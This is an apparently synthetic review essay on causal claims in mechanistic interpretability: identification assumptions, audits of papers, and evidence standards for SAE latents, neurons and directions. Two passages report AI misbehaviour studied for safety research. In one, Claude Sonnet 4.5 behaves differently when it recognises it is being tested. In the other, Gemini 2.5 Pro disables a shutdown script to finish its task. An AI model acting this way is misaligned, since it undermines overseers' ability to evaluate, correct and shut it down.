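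*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) focuses on the conditions that must hold for a measurement to support a causal conclusion, which economists call identification assumptions. For example, comparing the wages of people who did and didn't take a training course gives the course's effect only if the two groups would have earned the same without it. Similarly, a patch shows a unit's normal contribution only if it doesn't open a route that the model doesn't normally use.

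Lin and Liu want papers to say in the abstract whether they make a causal claim and, if so, what strategy supports it. The main text should list the assumptions in a numbered section. Authors should test each core assumption, show how the conclusion changes if it fails, or say what finding would count against it.

Lin and Liu's request is reasonable, but some of the assumptions they list apply only to stronger claims. For instance, they say that steering with an SAE leaves two assumptions untested, that the dictionary is canonical and that its latents can't be split further. Researchers need both assumptions to claim that a latent is one of the model's own basic units, but they can claim that adding its decoder vector changes behaviour without either.

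### What the audits found

Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers and found that none had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed their assumptions partly and four not at all. Five treated a validation score, such as how faithfully a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, as enough to support a causal claim, and three did so partly. The other two were mainly about how existing methods fail.

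Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and one person coded them, so we can't infer from the counts how common the problem is. In a second audit, two people coded 30 papers and again recorded no sections dedicated to assumptions. But they worked from titles, abstracts and basic publication details, and such a section would normally be in the body of a paper, so we can't conclude that these sections are missing.

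The coders also often disagreed about how much a paper disclosed. Their kappa was 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Lin and Liu think this is because papers state their assumptions unclearly, but judging papers by their abstracts could also have caused the disagreement. Of the 30 papers, 19 or 26 used a validation score in place of assumptions, depending on how disagreements were resolved.

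Some of Lin and Liu's summaries are wrong. They write that Bricken and colleagues studied GPT-2, but the model was a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They say the paper assumed its latents were atomic, although it reported that latents split in larger dictionaries and left open whether models are really made of them. They found no test in the paper that could have counted against its claims. But Bricken and colleagues considered that their latents might reflect only patterns in the data, and checked this by measuring the latents' effects on the output. Lin and Liu also say that Makelov and colleagues assumed the subspace they patched was the sole cause of the effect, when that paper's main point was that a successful patch doesn't show this. These mistakes make Lin and Liu's counts less reliable, but the case for stating assumptions doesn't depend on those counts.

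Joshi and colleagues audited wording instead, using a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, to compare 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. In 53.5% of the claims the model could score, the wording could imply a higher rung than the method supports. The figure fell to 47.0% when they stopped counting cases that rested only on conventional phrases, such as "the circuit" for the circuit the authors had found.

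The result depends heavily on who does the coding. When seven language models coded the same claims with identical instructions, their figures ranged from 34.4% to 65.6%. The rules also conflict, since the coding guide puts "encodes" on the highest rung, while the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer to authors puts it on the lowest. A probing paper that says a model "encodes" tense would overclaim by two rungs under the guide and not at all under the checklist. Joshi and colleagues present the audit as a measure of how easily readers could misunderstand the wording, and say it shouldn't count against the findings.

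### Grading the evidence

Lamsiyah and colleagues grade evidence by the claim it supports, so one experiment can be strong evidence for one claim and weak evidence for another. Their table, condensed here, covers SAE latents:

| Claim about a latent | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its description is right | Selected examples fit the label | The description predicts activity on new text, with and without the concept | It also handles near misses and tells the latent apart from similar ones |
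| It predicts an outcome | A correlation in the training data | It predicts the outcome on new data, next to a relevant baseline | It works on other kinds of data, and the baseline had the same information |
| It has a role in the model's mechanism | It is active alongside other latents, or behaviour changes without good controls | A targeted change has the predicted effect | Matched inputs, controls for reconstruction error, and tests for other routes |
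| It can control behaviour | A few successful examples | It beats a baseline, and researchers measured side effects | Baselines had equally careful tuning, and the effect is robust and lasting |

Which near misses to test depends on the latent's description. A latent for a grammatical property should stay active when researchers replace the words but keep the grammar, while a latent for a particular word need not. For the "coffee" latent, the revealing near miss was "coffin", a similarly spelled word that also activated it.

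The third row sets too low a standard in one respect. It would count the false "carry" unit found in Llama's addition as having moderate evidence for a role in the mechanism, because changing the unit had the predicted effect. Yet removing the unit barely affected the model's arithmetic. It is safer to treat a targeted change with the predicted effect as evidence only that changing the unit changes behaviour.

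The table also assumes that a latent is the right thing to study, which Hu and colleagues would treat as a hypothesis. To test it, researchers first have to state exactly what they want to explain. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the algorithm behind a task stayed fairly consistent across training and model sizes while the components that carried it out changed. In such a case, a claim about the algorithm would hold more widely than a claim about one neuron, which might hold only for one version of a model.

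### When success at a task is enough

Nanda and colleagues (2025), of Google DeepMind, propose a different standard in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They want researchers to measure progress on proxy tasks, which give clear results and track a larger goal, such as finding out whether a model is deceptive. If a method solves the task, it matters less whether its units are the ones the model uses.

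Their leading example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. This result was useful regardless of how the vector worked, because it exposed misbehaviour that the ordinary tests had missed.

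A stronger claim would be that 8% is the rate to expect in real use. It assumes that subtracting the vector made the model less aware of the test without making it less careful in general. To support it, researchers would need to compare the vector with equally large random ones and check its effects on unrelated behaviour.

Nanda and colleagues also describe how proxy tasks changed their minds about SAEs. They spent much of 2024 making SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately, but this taught them little about whether SAEs were useful. They learned more by testing the prediction that classifiers built on a few latents would work better on unfamiliar kinds of data. The prediction turned out to be mostly false. They still consider SAEs good for discovering things nobody was looking for.

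Some causal questions can be answered without examining neurons, directions or latents. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied, which supports a causal claim about the instructions.

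The main danger is that a method can do well on the proxy and fail at the real goal. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now". It could get a perfect benchmark score and still miss every model that lies without writing this. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports their approach, treats this as the main risk. Joshi and colleagues add that success on a proxy supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations under which the method would also succeed on the proxy but fail elsewhere.

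Task success is therefore enough when the claim is only about the task, the test cases resemble those in actual use, and the method beats simpler ones. A company that wants to filter harmful text can use whichever classifier makes the fewest mistakes on realistic messages. But if the company wants to predict how a model will behave in a situation it can't test, it needs some reason to think the same mechanism will operate there.

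The task also affects how precisely researchers have to find the unit. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a classifier can work with any reversible linear mixture of the relevant quantities, that steering may need only the right subspace, and that editing knowledge requires the individual elements. ROME's results only partly fit the last suggestion, since its edits worked at almost any layer but didn't carry over to related answers.

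The two positions overlap. Nanda and colleagues accept proxy tasks that test understanding, including any prediction that could turn out to be false. They cite a study in which researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and others who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. A prediction about which answers a swap will change and which it won't could also turn out to be false, so it counts as a proxy task by their standard.

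### The least evidence for each claim

The claim that a unit responds to X is weaker than the claim that X can be read from it, because the unit may respond to other things too. Intervening on a unit can also change the model's behaviour even if the unit doesn't carry information about X on ordinary inputs, so evidence for one row of the table below doesn't automatically support the claims in the rows above it.

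The claim that a unit is the only route for X's effect needs two tests. In the first, researchers change X in the input while holding the unit at its old value. If the claim is true, this should block the whole effect, whereas a backup route would let some of it through. In the second, they leave the input alone and give the unit the value it would have had if X had changed. This should produce the whole effect, but the test would fail if a second unit had to change at the same time.

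Even a unit that passes both tests may be only one link in a causal chain, and the other links would pass too. The claim should therefore name the layer, as in "the only route at layer 12".

Hu and colleagues describe a mouse experiment that shows why testing parts one at a time can mislead. While a mouse waited to make a planned movement, neurons in both halves of its brain showed preparatory activity. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity quickly recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity didn't recover before the waiting period ended. Either half could maintain the plan and restore the other.

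| Claim | Neuron | Direction | Dictionary latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| It responds to X | Its activation differs between inputs that are matched except for X | The projection differs between such inputs | The encoder's output differs between such inputs; a projection onto the decoder vector isn't a substitute |
| X can be read from it | Its value predicts X on new, varied text, including near misses | A probe trained on one dataset predicts X on another in which related concepts vary separately | Its value predicts X on new text, including cases that a more specific latent might absorb |
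| Changing it changes behaviour | Giving it a value from another real input has a larger effect than similar changes to comparable neurons | Moving activations along it has a larger effect than equally large random moves | Changing only its decoder contribution, with the reconstruction error kept, has a larger effect than equally large random changes |
| The model uses it for X | Swaps between real inputs change what depends on X and leave other things alone, and later components respond to what the neuron writes | The same swaps work on new inputs, and the part of the direction that affects the output also varies with X in normal runs | The same swaps work, and later layers respond to the latent's own vector, not just to other directions that overlap with it |
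| It is the only route | It passes the row above, holding it blocks the whole effect of X at that layer, and changing it alone produces the whole effect | The same, while everything perpendicular to the direction is free to change | The same, while the other latents and the reconstruction error are free to change |

Each cell covers only the inputs, model and layer that researchers tested. If they searched through many units to find a good one, they also need to test it on data they didn't use in the search.

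### Three claims reworded

The original experiments on the sentiment neuron support this statement: "A threshold on this neuron classifies IMDB reviews almost as accurately as a classifier that uses all 4,096 neurons. Holding the neuron at a fixed value changes the tone of the reviews that the model writes. We haven't tested how well the other neurons predict sentiment without it." They don't support the broader claim that the neuron holds almost all of the model's information about sentiment. Other researchers later ran the missing test and found that the remaining neurons predicted sentiment almost as well.

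A causal claim about the direction that a search found in GPT-2 small's layer 8 MLP should state that the direction was trained to change the model's answer. It should also include both copying results. Copying the direction's value from a sentence with the opposite name order removes almost half of the model's preference for the right name, but copying all of the layer's neurons doesn't reduce that preference. We therefore can't conclude that the layer normally carries the signal, and it would be too strong to claim that the layer represents the order of the names along this direction.

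Bricken and colleagues describe several of their latents as "functionally specific causal units which don't correspond to neurons". They had good evidence that these latents are specific and affect the output, but "units" can suggest that the model is divided up this way. For the Arabic latent, they could have written: "When this latent's value is above 5, 98% of the tokens are in Arabic script. Removing its contribution makes our one-layer model worse at predicting Arabic text, and holding it at its maximum makes the model produce Arabic. Its decoder vector has sizeable weights on at least 27 neurons, and no single neuron behaves like the latent. Other latents in the same dictionary also respond to Arabic, and a dictionary of a different size might divide Arabic script among its latents differently."
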